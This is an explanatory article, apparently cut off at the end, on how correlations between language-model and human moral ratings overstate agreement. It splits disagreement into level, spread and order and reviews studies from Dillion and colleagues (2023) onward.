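# Correlation and absolute agreement between language model and human moral ratings

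## How moral ratings from models and people are compared

Psychologists who study moral judgment often ask people to rate short descriptions of actions, such as yelling at a server or returning a lost wallet, on a numerical scale from very bad to very good. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can rate the same actions on the same scale. To measure how closely the model's ratings resemble people's, researchers usually use the Pearson correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is high when the actions that people rate high are also the ones that the model rates high. Correlations above 0.9 are common. A model can reach such a correlation even if its ratings are consistently much lower than people's, or much closer to the ends of the scale.

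Much of the method's popularity goes back to a short journal article by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023). It reported a correlation of 0.95 between ratings from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and average human ratings of 464 scenarios, which ranged from stealing a parking space to pushing a man out of the path of a car. The scenarios and human ratings came from five earlier psychology papers, so the researchers only had to collect the model's ratings. The scale ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), and its finer gradations were part of the achievement. Older models had predicted yes-or-no verdicts with a correlation of 0.79, but such verdicts don't show that murder is worse than lying.

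One of the five papers used a five-point scale that measured only how wrong each action was, so its averages had to be converted to the same scale as the rest. Any linear conversion leaves the correlation within that paper's items unchanged, but how high or low their averages are depends on the conversion chosen. A pooled data set of this kind is therefore poorly suited to finding differences in the level of ratings.

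The prompt gave GPT-3.5 an instruction, some example scenarios with ratings, and then the scenario to rate. Dillion and colleagues set aside 16 scenarios from one of the five papers as examples. *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, a later review of such experiments, reports that each prompt showed four of them, drawn at random. Besides the answer format, the examples show the model roughly where people place actions on the scale, so they may bring its ratings closer to human ones in level as well as in order.

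A model might also do well because its training text contained the scenarios. According to the same review, the researchers checked for this by giving GPT-3.5 the opening words of a scenario and comparing its continuation with the real text. The continuations differed, which they took as evidence against memorisation. This evidence is fairly weak, because a model can learn from a passage without being able to reproduce it, and the check did not cover the published ratings.

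Dillion and colleagues also split the human raters in one of the five data sets by gender and by age, and the correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and the human ratings stayed above 0.93 in every group. GPT-3.5 outperformed Delphi, a model that other researchers built specifically for moral judgment.

The article makes more cautious claims than its reputation suggests. Its authors called the finding "just one anecdote" and declined to make strong claims about how far models judge as people do. They suggested that moral ratings might be an unusually easy case because they depend so much on features that are plain in a text (intent, damage and a vulnerable victim). They also reported cases where GPT-3.5 and people disagreed. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. They expected models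 to do best at general estimates for Western English speakers. They warned that any one model can act as only a single participant, since it tends to reduce the variety of human judgments to one typical opinion.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) thought these cautions did not go far enough. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, they replied that human subjects are indispensable to moral psychology in several ways. Axios simplified the number in *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior*, reporting that the system's responses "correlated 95%" with human ones, which is easy to mistake for 95% agreement. Correlation does not measure how many ratings match, so r = 0.95 is possible even if none of the 464 model ratings equals the human one.

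### From single answers to item means

In a rating study, each action or scenario is an item. For *Impression formation stimuli*, the paper that supplied the 16 examples, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2022) wrote or adapted 160 statements about a "Person X". They recruited 400 people, each of whom rated 40 statements from −4 (very morally bad) to 4 (very morally good), which gave 16,000 moral ratings, or 100 per statement. The average of a statement's 100 ratings is its item mean. The statement about closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbor could get in had an item mean of −2.08.

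To compute an item-level correlation, researchers pair the human group's number for each item with the model's number for the same item, then correlate the pairs. The correlation does not use individual people's answers directly. Dillion and colleagues' correlation of 0.95 is therefore based on 464 pairs, regardless of how many thousands of answers went into them.

An item's mean rating depends on the question asked and the people sampled, as well as on the action. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected new human ratings for 30 of the 464 scenarios. The scale again ran from −4 to 4, but its ends were labelled "extremely unethical" and "extremely ethical". The 374 participants each rated either the original items or a reworded set. The elevator item averaged −2.36, close to the earlier figure. The mean for always paying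 off one's debts before buying things for oneself rose from 1.85 to 2.56, a larger shift than sampling error would easily produce. The mean ratings of two human groups can thus differ by more than half a point on the same item.

For a model, the item mean is an average over repeated runs. Schröder and colleagues gave each query to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ten times. They published item means for people and GPT-4o-mini on the original wording (the thirty-action data). People and the model used the same scale and instructions, so both the ratings and their order can be compared.

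Averaging can make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose the worse of two moral violations. They used twelve sets of choices, which varied the severity of the violations and the order of presentation. Averaged over all twelve sets, the choices of four models implied a consistent ranking of moral principles. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. The models made choices rather than giving ratings, but averaging ratings over several prompt wordings could hide similar instability.

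### Two kinds of spread

In these studies, "spread" can refer to either of two standard deviations, which measure how far numbers typically lie from their average.

Spread across items is the standard deviation of the item means, which shows how far apart a group or a model places different actions. It is large in the data of Mickelberg and colleagues, where the item means run from −3.78 for pushing an amputee in front of a train to 3.63 for turning one's home into a shelter for flood victims. If the raters had put every action between −1 and 1, the spread would be small, even with the actions in the same order.

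The spread across respondents is the standard deviation of the individual ratings of one item, and it shows how much people disagree about that item. Mickelberg and colleagues found a mean rating of 1.02 both for learning an impressive dance routine for a friend's wedding and for forgiving a partner who had cheated for two years. The standard deviation was 1.29 for the dance and 1.95 for the forgiveness, so people disagreed much more about the forgiveness. An item-level correlation doesn't reflect this difference because it uses only the item means.

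In the thirty-action data, the human mean for executing a squad of surrendering enemy troops was −2.49, with a standard deviation of 2.37. Given that mean and a scale that stops at −4, a standard deviation that large is possible only if some raters put the execution above zero, on the ethical side. Those ratings may have been sincere or careless. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer in all ten runs, so its mean was −4 and its standard deviation was 0. The model's standard deviation measures variation between runs of one program rather than disagreement in a group, which illustrates the "single participant" warning.

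### Whose ratings serve as the reference

A crowd reference is a set of item means from people who sign up for paid online tasks on platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. It is quick and cheap to collect, and most comparisons of moral ratings use one. Schröder and colleagues recruited through Prolific, as did Mickelberg and colleagues, who called their participants a convenience sample, meaning people chosen because they were easy to reach.

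A population reference is a set of item means from a sample drawn at random from a whole population, or credibly adjusted to match one. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to this standard by using country-level scores on moral topics from the World Values Survey and Pew. It still compared models with people by correlation, this time within each country, and the results were much more mixed. Some models correlated strongly with local views in many countries, while some of Meta's large Llama models had correlations that were near zero or negative. The change of reference may not explain the difference in results, because the items and the method of scoring the models also changed.

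The underlying worry is how anyone knows that a sample represents the population. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, raised it with Axios in 2023 and regarded it as a question for all of social science, with or without AI.

### Level, spread and order

A model's mean ratings for each item can differ from people's in level, in spread across items, or in order. The invented numbers below give one example of each, with four actions and three imaginary models.

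| Action | People | Model A (level) | Model B (spread) | Model C (order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | −2 | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Jumping a queue | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Feeding a stranger's parking meter | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Donating blood | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Model A rates every action one point lower than people do. The gap between the averages, here one point, is the level difference. Model B has the same average as people, but its ratings are twice as far from zero, so it rates a minor rudeness as a serious wrong. Model C uses the same four numbers as people but assigns them to the wrong actions, rating queue-jumping as worse than breaking a promise and feeding the meter as better than donating blood. Uneven spacing counts as a difference in order here, because a model that keeps the ranking but shrinks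 some gaps between ratings and widens others also loses some correlation.

The correlation in the bottom row depends on the kind of error and hardly at all on its size. Models A and C both differ from the human rating by exactly one point on every action, yet A has a perfect correlation and C does not. Model B also has a perfect correlation, even though its average error of 1.5 points is the largest of the three. B would rank last on absolute agreement, which measures how close the ratings themselves are.

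Real data mix these differences. In the thirty-action data, people rated the elevator item −2.36 and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.47. For paying off debts first, the ratings were 2.56 and 3.70. The model's ratings are farther from zero in both directions, which is a difference in spread. The order also changes in places. People rated leaving children alone in a car on a hot day (−3.35) as worse than executing the surrendering troops (−2.49), while GPT-4o-mini rated the executions as slightly worse (−4.00, compared with −3.90 for leaving the children). The correlation over all 30 items was still 0.99.

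### The practice since 2023

Dillion and colleagues obtained the original result with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. (Schröder and colleagues describe the model as GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the 2023 article names text-davinci-003.) Text-davinci-003 became unavailable on January 4, 2024, under the schedule in OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, so anyone repeating the experiment now has to use a different model.

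Researchers still report correlations when comparing moral ratings from models and people. Schröder and colleagues, who set out to show that models do not simulate human psychology, found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between ratings from people and four models on the original wording, and described the ratings as "nearly identical". But in the same data, a human rating of −2.36 corresponds to a model rating of −3.47.

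Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar or high price. They reused the 464 scenarios to check, by correlation, that a pattern in the models' internal activity tracked human moral ratings. They also had models rate 68 new sentences from −10 to 10 and compared these ratings with each sentence's mean rating from 41 Prolific raters. The moral ratings of three open models correlated with the human ones at 0.91, 0.97 and 0.98, which Cho and colleagues took to suggest "faithful representations of moral value". Correlation is a reasonable tool for studying what the ratings vary with, as they did, but it would not have revealed a model that rated every sentence three points lower than people did.

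Sometimes the correlation is calculated from very few points. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares people with five models on a whistleblowing case in four versions: no report, an internal report, an external report and a public report. Each correlation is calculated from just four averages. The correlations for judgments of character held steady when the respondents were resampled, but for one of the motives, concern for others, the plausible values covered most of the range from −1 to 1.

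## What a correlation measures and why it is easily high

The Pearson correlation compares two sets of ratings after removing each set's own average and its own spread. Let h stand for the human item means, m for the model's item means, and h̄ and m̄ for their averages over all the items. The formula is

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(m − m̄)²]

where Σ means adding up over the items. Each item contributes a product to the numerator: the distance of its human rating from the human average, times the distance of its model rating from the model's average. The product is positive when both ratings fall on the same side of their averages, and large when both are far out. The denominator rescales the total so that r always lies between −1 and 1.

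Suppose people rate five actions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −2, −0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4. The human average is 0 and the model's is 1, so the differences from the average are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for people, and −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 for the model. Multiplying the two differences for each action and adding the results gives 15. The squared differences add up to 10 for people and 22.5 for the model, and the square root of 10 × 22.5 is also 15. So the correlation is r = 15/15 = 1, even though the model's ratings are 1 point higher on average, are 1.5 times as spread out, and match the human rating on only one of the five actions.

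This happens with any numbers. If a model adds a constant c to all its ratings, its average also rises by c, so every distance m − m̄ stays the same, and so does r. If it multiplies all its ratings by a positive number b, every distance grows b-fold. The numerator and denominator of r then both grow b-fold, so b cancels. A negative b would flip the sign of r. The toy model's ratings are exactly 1.5 times the human ones plus 1, so its correlation is perfect.

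The workshop slides *Person-Target Profiling* (2003), for industrial psychologists, use two sets of test scores to show that correlation does not depend on differences in level or spread. The correlation between the raw scores was 0.99, and it stayed the same after the difference in level was removed and again after the difference in spread was removed.

The correlation coefficient r does not depend on the units of the two variables, which is what a researcher wants for many purposes. Height and weight, for example, have no common unit, so a measure of how they vary together has to work without one. Moral ratings from people and models usually share a scale, so a one-point difference between them is meaningful, but r does not measure it.

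### Ranks instead of ratings

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is the Pearson correlation of ranks. The lowest-rated action gets rank 1, the next lowest rank 2, and so on, separately for people and for the model. ρ equals 1 whenever the two orders are the same, however unevenly the model spaces its ratings. If a model gave the five actions above −4, −3.9, 0, 0.1 and 4, r would fall to 0.95 while ρ stayed at 1. Comparing r with ρ can therefore help distinguish uneven spacing from a wrong order.

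The rank correlation ρ contains even less information about absolute agreement than r does, because ranks omit the sizes of the gaps between ratings as well as their level and spread. One advantage of ranks is that every step in the order counts equally, so ρ falls when a model shuffles actions that people rate close together. Such shuffling barely changes r if other actions are rated much higher or lower.

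### Splitting the difference into three parts

The mean squared difference is a simple measure that, unlike a correlation, depends on level and spread. It is the average, over all items, of the squared difference between the model's rating and the human rating. It is exactly the sum of three parts, one each for differences in level, spread and order.

Write d for the difference m − h. For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

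mean of d² = (m̄ − h̄)² + variance of d

The variance of a difference depends on the correlation. With s_m and s_h for the two spreads across items (standard deviations that divide by the number of items),

variance of d = s_m² + s_h² − 2r·s_m·s_h

Subtracting 2·s_m·s_h and adding it back turns the right-hand side into (s_m − s_h)² + 2(1 − r)·s_m·s_h. The whole is then

mean squared difference = (m̄ − h̄)² + (s_m − s_h)² + 2(1 − r)·s_m·s_h

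In the toy case, the level term is 1² = 1. The spreads are 2.12 and 1.41, so the spread term is 0.5. The order term is 0 because r = 1. The total is 1.5, which equals the mean of the five squared differences.

The correlation appears only in the order term, and it doesn't determine that term's size by itself. With r = 0.95, the order term is 0.1 if both spreads are 1 point and 0.9 if both are 3 points.

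Psychologists met this problem when they compared people's profiles, each a person's scores on a series of tests. In 1953 Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described a profile by its elevation (the average score), its scatter (how far the scores lie from that average) and its shape (what remains after removing both). With actions in place of tests, elevation corresponds to the level term, scatter to the spread term and shape to the order term. Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, credits Raymond Cattell with a similar three-way division in 1949. Budescu defined shape more narrowly, as rank order alone. Under that definition, the order term above contains some uneven spacing as well as shape.

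Budescu also argued that correlations are so popular partly because they always lie between −1 and 1, so readers feel they know what a value means. Cronbach and Gleser preferred a distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. It reflects all three components but can take any positive value, which makes it hard to interpret or compare.

Some researchers of the time used the Q-sort, which fixes the level and spread of answers in advance. A person sorts statements into piles of fixed size, from least to most characteristic, so everyone's answers have the same average and spread. Warrington (1953), in *The Comparative Efficiency of Three Test Designs for Measuring Similarity Between Persons*, reports Cronbach and Gleser's warning that this forcing may lose information. A correlation also removes level and spread, but only after people have given their ratings, so researchers can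 still go back to the originals.

The closest precedent for the language-model studies is a technical report by Cronbach (1954), *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*. At the time, psychologists measured empathy by asking one person to predict another's answers to a questionnaire and scoring the errors. Cronbach showed that such a score mixes several abilities, including the ability to predict the average answer to each question, which he called stereotype accuracy. An item-level correlation between a model and people measures only the correlational part of stereotype accuracy.

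Cronbach's example used data from Cornell University, where eight job candidates interviewed one another and predicted how their partners would answer eight questions. One judge's predicted averages correlated 0.92 with the true ones. But the judge scored badly on stereotype accuracy because the predicted averages varied far more between questions than the true ones did (standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.44). By the formula above, the spread and order terms add up to 0.16. Halving the predicted differences between questions would have reduced that total to 0.03 without changing the correlation. He stressed that eight people were enough only for an illustration.

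Cronbach showed that squared error is smallest when the spread of a judge's predictions equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation, r. A judge who is only moderately good at telling items apart should therefore make only moderate distinctions. At r = 0.40, he wrote, a judge who makes extreme distinctions may do worse than one who makes none. A calibration slope is based on the same idea. The algebra also applies to language models, so a model that makes extreme distinctions needs a very high correlation to justify them.

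Cronbach also cited a study by Lorge and Diamond in which judges estimated how many people would pass each item of an ability test. The poorest judges' estimates correlated 0.56 with the actual numbers. After the researchers told these judges the true difficulty of a few items, the correlation rose to 0.73. Rated examples in a prompt may help a language model in the same way.

### Thirty actions and their rewordings

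Schröder and colleagues tested whether the high correlations depend on familiar wording. They suspected that the scenarios in Dillion and colleagues' study resembled text that models had seen in training. If so, a model that relies on similar wording could rate those scenarios as people do but misjudge a sentence with nearly the same words and a different meaning.

They put their 30 scenarios in the form "Person X did this" and wrote a second version of each, sometimes changing only one letter. Cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". Lashing a pony with a whip became lashing it with a blade of grass. Of the 400 people they recruited in the United States, 374 passed an attention check. Their average age was about 40.

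Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Centaur, which other researchers had made by further training that Llama model on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Each model also saw some example scenarios with ratings. The instructions for both models and people warned that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors, so "shave" was not meant to be read as a misprint.

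The models' near-perfect correlations with people fell sharply on the reworded actions.

| | People, original actions | People, reworded actions | Model's own two sets | Average shift after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |

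The first two columns of numbers are correlations between each model's ratings and people's ratings of the same wording. The third is the correlation between a rater's ratings of the original and reworded versions, and the last is the average size of the change, in points.

People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. People rated working to free wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and working to free rightfully convicted ones at −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81. People rated closing the elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in at 1.22, while the model rated it at −3.28. The model gave −3.90 to running on the course during a marathon in order to win, slightly worse than its rating for taking a shortcut. Its rating had the opposite sign from people's for eight of the 30 reworded actions, though a few of those human averages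 were close to zero.

In the article's correlation table, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original sentences correlated 0.52 with people's ratings of the reworded ones. Its ratings of the reworded sentences correlated 0.53 with those same human ratings. Having the model rate the new actions, rather than the original ones, barely improved the prediction of people's views of them.

Llama and Centaur came closer to the human correlation of 0.54. Their original and reworded ratings correlated at 0.80 and 0.83, respectively, and neither difference from the human figure was significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers therefore also fitted regression lines that predicted reworded ratings from original ones. Separate lines for people and for each of these models fitted significantly better than a shared line. Centaur's results closely resembled Llama's, so its extra training on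 psychology experiments had made little difference.

The human averages for the reworded actions have a narrower spread than those for the originals (1.27 points instead of 2.89), which by itself lowers a correlation. For GPT-4o-mini, though, the narrowing alone would lower the correlation from 0.99 to about 0.95, well above the observed 0.53. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may well rate reworded actions, such as the one with the mosquito, more accurately. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) also cites a more favourable result from Lutz and colleagues, who found that some models, with careful prompts, approximated the distribution of human answers on a range of social science tasks.

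### The thirty actions split into level, spread and order

The item means for people and GPT-4o-mini provide more information than the correlation alone. The table gives them for the original wording, with the actions shortened.

| Bad actions | People | Model | Good actions | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking a baby until it nearly died | −3.49 | −4.00 | Housing a sick sister's children | 3.40 | 3.89 |
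| Leaving children in a hot car | −3.35 | −3.90 | Seeking a lost briefcase's owner | 3.36 | 3.64 |
| Spreading a false rumor | −3.14 | −3.85 | Helping a wheelchair user cross | 3.32 | 3.76 |
| Extending one's home with tax money | −3.09 | −3.88 | Offering to pay a bereaved friend's debts | 3.26 | 3.86 |
| Keeping a wife from leaving home | −3.00 | −3.98 | Offering to help paint a neighbor's house | 3.22 | 3.36 |
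| Cutting an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 | Driving an hour to fetch a friend | 3.14 | 3.78 |
| Eating pizza off a dead body | −2.82 | −4.00 | Shielding a partner from debris | 3.12 | 4.00 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 | Giving away a coat in the cold | 3.09 | 3.04 |
| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon | −2.51 | −3.80 | Rescuing an injured kitten | 3.05 | 3.78 |
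| Executing surrendering troops | −2.49 | −4.00 | Volunteering at a runaway shelter | 3.01 | 3.79 |
| Closing the elevator on a neighbor | −2.36 | −3.47 | Missing part of a concert to help a colleague | 2.90 | 2.96 |
| Breaking a captive's hand for information | −2.30 | −3.94 | Admitting to getting too much change | 2.85 | 3.85 |
| Copying answers in an exam | −2.24 | −3.80 | Campaigning for wrongly convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
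| Whipping a pony | −1.96 | −3.58 | Shaving one's head for a partner with cancer | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| | | | Paying debts before buying things | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| | | | Refusing a job with an arms maker | 2.40 | 3.86 |

The following figures are new calculations from these means and do not appear in the article. The human ratings average 0.31 and the model's average 0.16. The spread across items is 2.89 for people and 3.77 for the model. The correlation (r) is 0.991. The mean squared difference is 1.00, so a typical gap between the two ratings is about one point on a scale eight points long.

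| Part | Calculation | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | (0.16 − 0.31)² | 0.02 | 2% |
| Spread | (3.77 − 2.89)² | 0.78 | 78% |
| Order | 2 × (1 − 0.991) × 3.77 × 2.89 | 0.20 | 20% |

So the correlation reflects a fifth of the disagreement. The other four fifths could have been ten times as large without changing r from 0.991, if the scale had room. Most of the disagreement comes from the model spreading its ratings more widely than people do. A model's ratings can also be too narrowly spread. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* cites a preregistered study in which the averages correlated almost perfectly although the model used a much narrower range than people.

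Level accounts for a small share of the mean squared difference here, but that share depends on the mix of actions. GPT-4o-mini rated the 14 bad actions 1.11 points lower than people on average and the 16 good ones 0.69 points higher. Over the full set these gaps nearly cancel, so the ratings look like they differ in spread. If the set had only the 14 bad actions, level would account for 90% of the mean squared difference, and the model would seem harsher than people.

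### Items that run from atrocity to kindness

A high correlation is easy to reach when people's mean ratings differ widely across items. Suppose a model's ratings equal those means plus random errors with a standard deviation of half a point. The correlation will be about 0.99 if the means have a standard deviation of 3 points, but only about 0.71 if they have a standard deviation of half a point.

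People's average ratings of the thirty actions form two widely separated clusters, with none between −1.96 and 2.40. The gap between the good and bad clusters accounts for 98% of the variance in these averages, so a model can achieve a very high correlation by telling good actions from bad.

A rater can correlate highly with people just by sorting actions into good and bad. An imaginary rater who gives every good action 3 and every bad action −3 would rate shaking a baby until it nearly dies exactly as bad as copying in an exam. Yet its correlation with people would be 0.992, slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini's 0.991. Its ratings would also be closer to people's in absolute terms, with a mean squared difference of 0.17, compared with 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini. Sorting the actions into good and bad is a real achievement for a computer program, and older programs would have struggled with it, but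 it requires much less agreement than the word "identical" suggests.

Within each clump, the model's ratings correlate much less strongly with people's: r is 0.56 among the 14 bad actions and −0.09 among the 16 good ones. People gave some of their lowest positive ratings to refusing the arms job, campaigning for the prisoners and shaving one's head, while the model rated all three above rescuing a kitten. The model gave its lowest positive ratings to helping the colleague and giving away the coat.

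Both correlations are based on few items, so their standard 95% intervals are wide, from about −0.56 to 0.42 for the good actions and from about 0.05 to 0.84 for the bad ones. The correlation of 0.56 for the bad actions also depends heavily on the elevator and the pony, the two bad actions the model judged most leniently. Without them, it drops to 0.27.

The ends of the scale also limit the differences that ratings can express. GPT-4o-mini rated all 14 bad actions between −4.00 and −3.47, with three at exactly −4. A model that gave the lowest rating to both executing prisoners and eating off a corpse could not express that it considered the first far worse. Low correlations within the clumps may therefore come partly from the model's tendency to use extreme ratings, rather than from a failure to see which act is worse. Extending the scale at both ends, or asking the model to choose the worse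 of two actions, could separate these explanations.

Spearman's ρ is less sensitive than Pearson's r to the gap between the clumps. For the thirty actions, ρ is 0.78 and r is 0.99. A model that put every action on the correct side of zero but ordered the actions on each side at random would average a ρ of 0.75. Reporting ρ beside r would have given the article's readers some warning that most of the 0.99 comes from the gap. But ρ slightly understates the agreement, because it counts a difference of 0.01 between two human means, which is well within sampling error, as a full step in the order.

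### Averaging over many raters

The other common cause of high correlations is averaging. One person's rating of an action depends on their opinions, how they read the sentence and whether they were paying attention. Averaging over many people largely cancels these individual differences and leaves what the ratings have in common. A model that tracks this common part will correlate far better with the mean rating of each action than with any one person's ratings.

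Averaging over a model's runs has a similar effect. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, among them morality, pleasantness and concreteness. They compared single answers given with randomness switched off with averages of five answers given with randomness left on. The averages correlated better with human ratings for all ten models and all 14 qualities, by 0.032 on average, probably because an average can fall between whole numbers and so also reflects how close the model came to giving a neighbouring rating.

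The correlations were only moderate, averaging between 0.48 and 0.67. Words from all over the dictionary are a harder test than scenarios that psychologists wrote to be clearly good or bad, although the task differed in other ways too. Kriegmair and Wulff also found that constant offsets between models were especially large for morality, with some models rating words consistently higher than others did. Correlating each model's ratings with people's would not reveal those offsets.

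Averaging does not help a researcher who wants to know about individuals. If half of the raters give an action 3 and the other half −3, the item mean is 0. A model that always rates this action 0 matches the mean exactly but differs from every rater by 3 points.

### How unreliable human averages limit the correlation

With few raters, the human item means still contain a good deal of chance, and no model can predict chance. The reliability of the item means is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between items. If V is the variance of the true item means, σ² the variance of individual ratings of one item, and k the number of raters per item,

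reliability = V / (V + σ²/k)

The observed correlation is, on average, the correlation between the true means multiplied by the square roots of the human and model reliabilities. A model whose ratings followed the true human means perfectly would therefore reach a correlation of only the square root of the human reliability, which is 0.90 if the reliability is 0.81.

In the thirty-action data, people's ratings of a single action typically had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, or 1.4 for the good actions alone. If the participants were divided evenly between the two wordings, about 187 people rated each action. We can use these figures to roughly estimate the limit for different numbers of raters.

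| Raters per action | Limit on r, all 30 actions | Limit on r, 16 good actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 187 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Reliability thus depends as much on the range of the items as on the number of raters. With ten raters per action, a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.98 over all thirty actions, but only about 0.54 among the good actions, whose true means differ by only a few tenths of a point. Testing whether a model can distinguish a kind act from a slightly kinder one requires well over a hundred raters per item.

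The limits in the table are probably a little low because they were calculated as if all disagreement between people were chance. Some of it arises because some raters are harsher than others on everything. When the same people rate every action, as they did here, a harsh rater lowers all the item means equally and doesn't change their order.

With about 187 raters, random error in the human means would still allow a correlation of up to 0.94 among the good actions, so it cannot explain the correlation of −0.09. It cannot explain the drop after rewording either. People disagreed more about the reworded actions, with a typical standard deviation of about 2.2 points, but the limit for that set is still about 0.99.

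Researchers sometimes divide an observed correlation by its limit to estimate what it would have been with an unlimited number of raters. For example, an observed correlation of 0.81 with a limit of 0.90 becomes 0.90. This removes the effect of chance on the order of the items but does not correct differences in level or spread. A large, reliable sample can also be biased. If people who sign up for paid studies all rate one point more harshly than people who don't, adding more of them makes the item means steadier but leaves them one point too low.

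## Differences in level and spread found in moral ratings, and whether they matter

Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University and his colleagues compared 940 people's average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from two OpenAI models. These were text-davinci-003, which produced the 0.95 correlation in 2023, and GPT-4o, from 2024. The predictions correlated highly with the human averages. But ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), a summary of the team's article in *Scientific Reports*.

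A count like this depends on the number of raters as well as the size of the gaps. If 900 people rate a situation and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their average has a standard error of only 0.05, so a significance test would detect a gap of 0.1. The disagreement is widespread, since there are 52 gaps, but how much it matters depends on their size. The university calls the gaps meaningful.

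ChatGPT tended to rate good and neutral situations as better than people did, and bad ones as worse. Excess spread explains only part of this. Suppose a model's ratings follow the line m = a + b·h, where h is the human average. The gap is then

m − h = a + (b − 1)h

On a scale from −4 to 4, a model with b = 1.3 and a = 0 rates an action at 3 too high by 0.9, an action at −3 too low by 0.9, and a neutral action correctly. It overrates neutral actions only if a is positive. With a = 0.3, the gaps become +1.2 for the good action, −0.6 for the bad one and +0.3 for the neutral one. So if people's average ratings of the neutral situations were near the middle of the scale, ChatGPT's ratings were too favorable overall as well as too spread out.

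### Clumped ratings

One of the two models used only nine different scores for the 60 situations, so at least seven situations shared the same score. The other model used 16 different scores, while the human averages took 57 different values. ChatGPT gave identical ratings to situations that people saw as very different.

Clumping at whole numbers barely lowers a model's correlation with human ratings. Suppose a model reproduced every human average exactly but rounded it to the nearest whole number. Rounding adds an error with a variance of about 1/12, so r would be about √(V / (V + 1/12)), where V is the variance of the human item means. If those means have a standard deviation of 2 points, V is 4 and r is about 0.99.

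Some of the difference between 9 and 57 may come from comparing single answers with averages. A person rating 60 situations in whole numbers on a nine-point scale can't use more than nine values either, while an average of hundreds of ratings can take hundreds of values. Averaging a model's ratings over several runs also allows more values. In the thirty-action data, GPT-4o-mini's averages of ten runs take 23 different values, although 19 of them lie within half a point of an end of the scale.

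### Shifts in level

Summaries of these results often call models "more extreme" than people. This phrase conflates three faults that can occur independently: ratings that are too high or too low overall, too much spread across items, and too little spread across respondents.

The level of a model's ratings often depends on the kind of action. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate the Moral Foundations Vignettes, 116 short descriptions of possible wrongs, on a scale with every point labeled, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Scott Clifford and colleagues had published average human ratings of the vignettes in 2015. The vignettes are based on moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues trace moral intuitions to a handful of separate concerns. American liberals give most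 weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh these about equally with loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Kirgis subtracted the average human rating of each vignette from the model's rating, then averaged the differences for each company's models and each concern. The sign of the result shows whether the models' ratings were higher or lower than the human ratings on average.

| Concern | Example of a violation | Models compared with people |
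|---|---|---|
| Care | Chuckling at an amputee on the subway | More severe |
| Fairness | Copying answers in a makeup exam | More severe |
| Liberty | Telling a fiancée to switch political party | More severe |
| Loyalty | Joking with competitors about one's company's bad year | Less severe (largest gap) |
| Authority | Taking the car against a father's orders | Less severe |
| Sanctity | Having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it | Less severe |
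| Social norms only | Refusing to replace a rotary phone | Less severe, except for xAI's and Meta's models |

The models ranked the categories roughly as humans did. The gap was largest for loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. Kirgis suggests, but did not test, that loyalty in these stories tends to conflict with honesty, which companies directly train their models to show.

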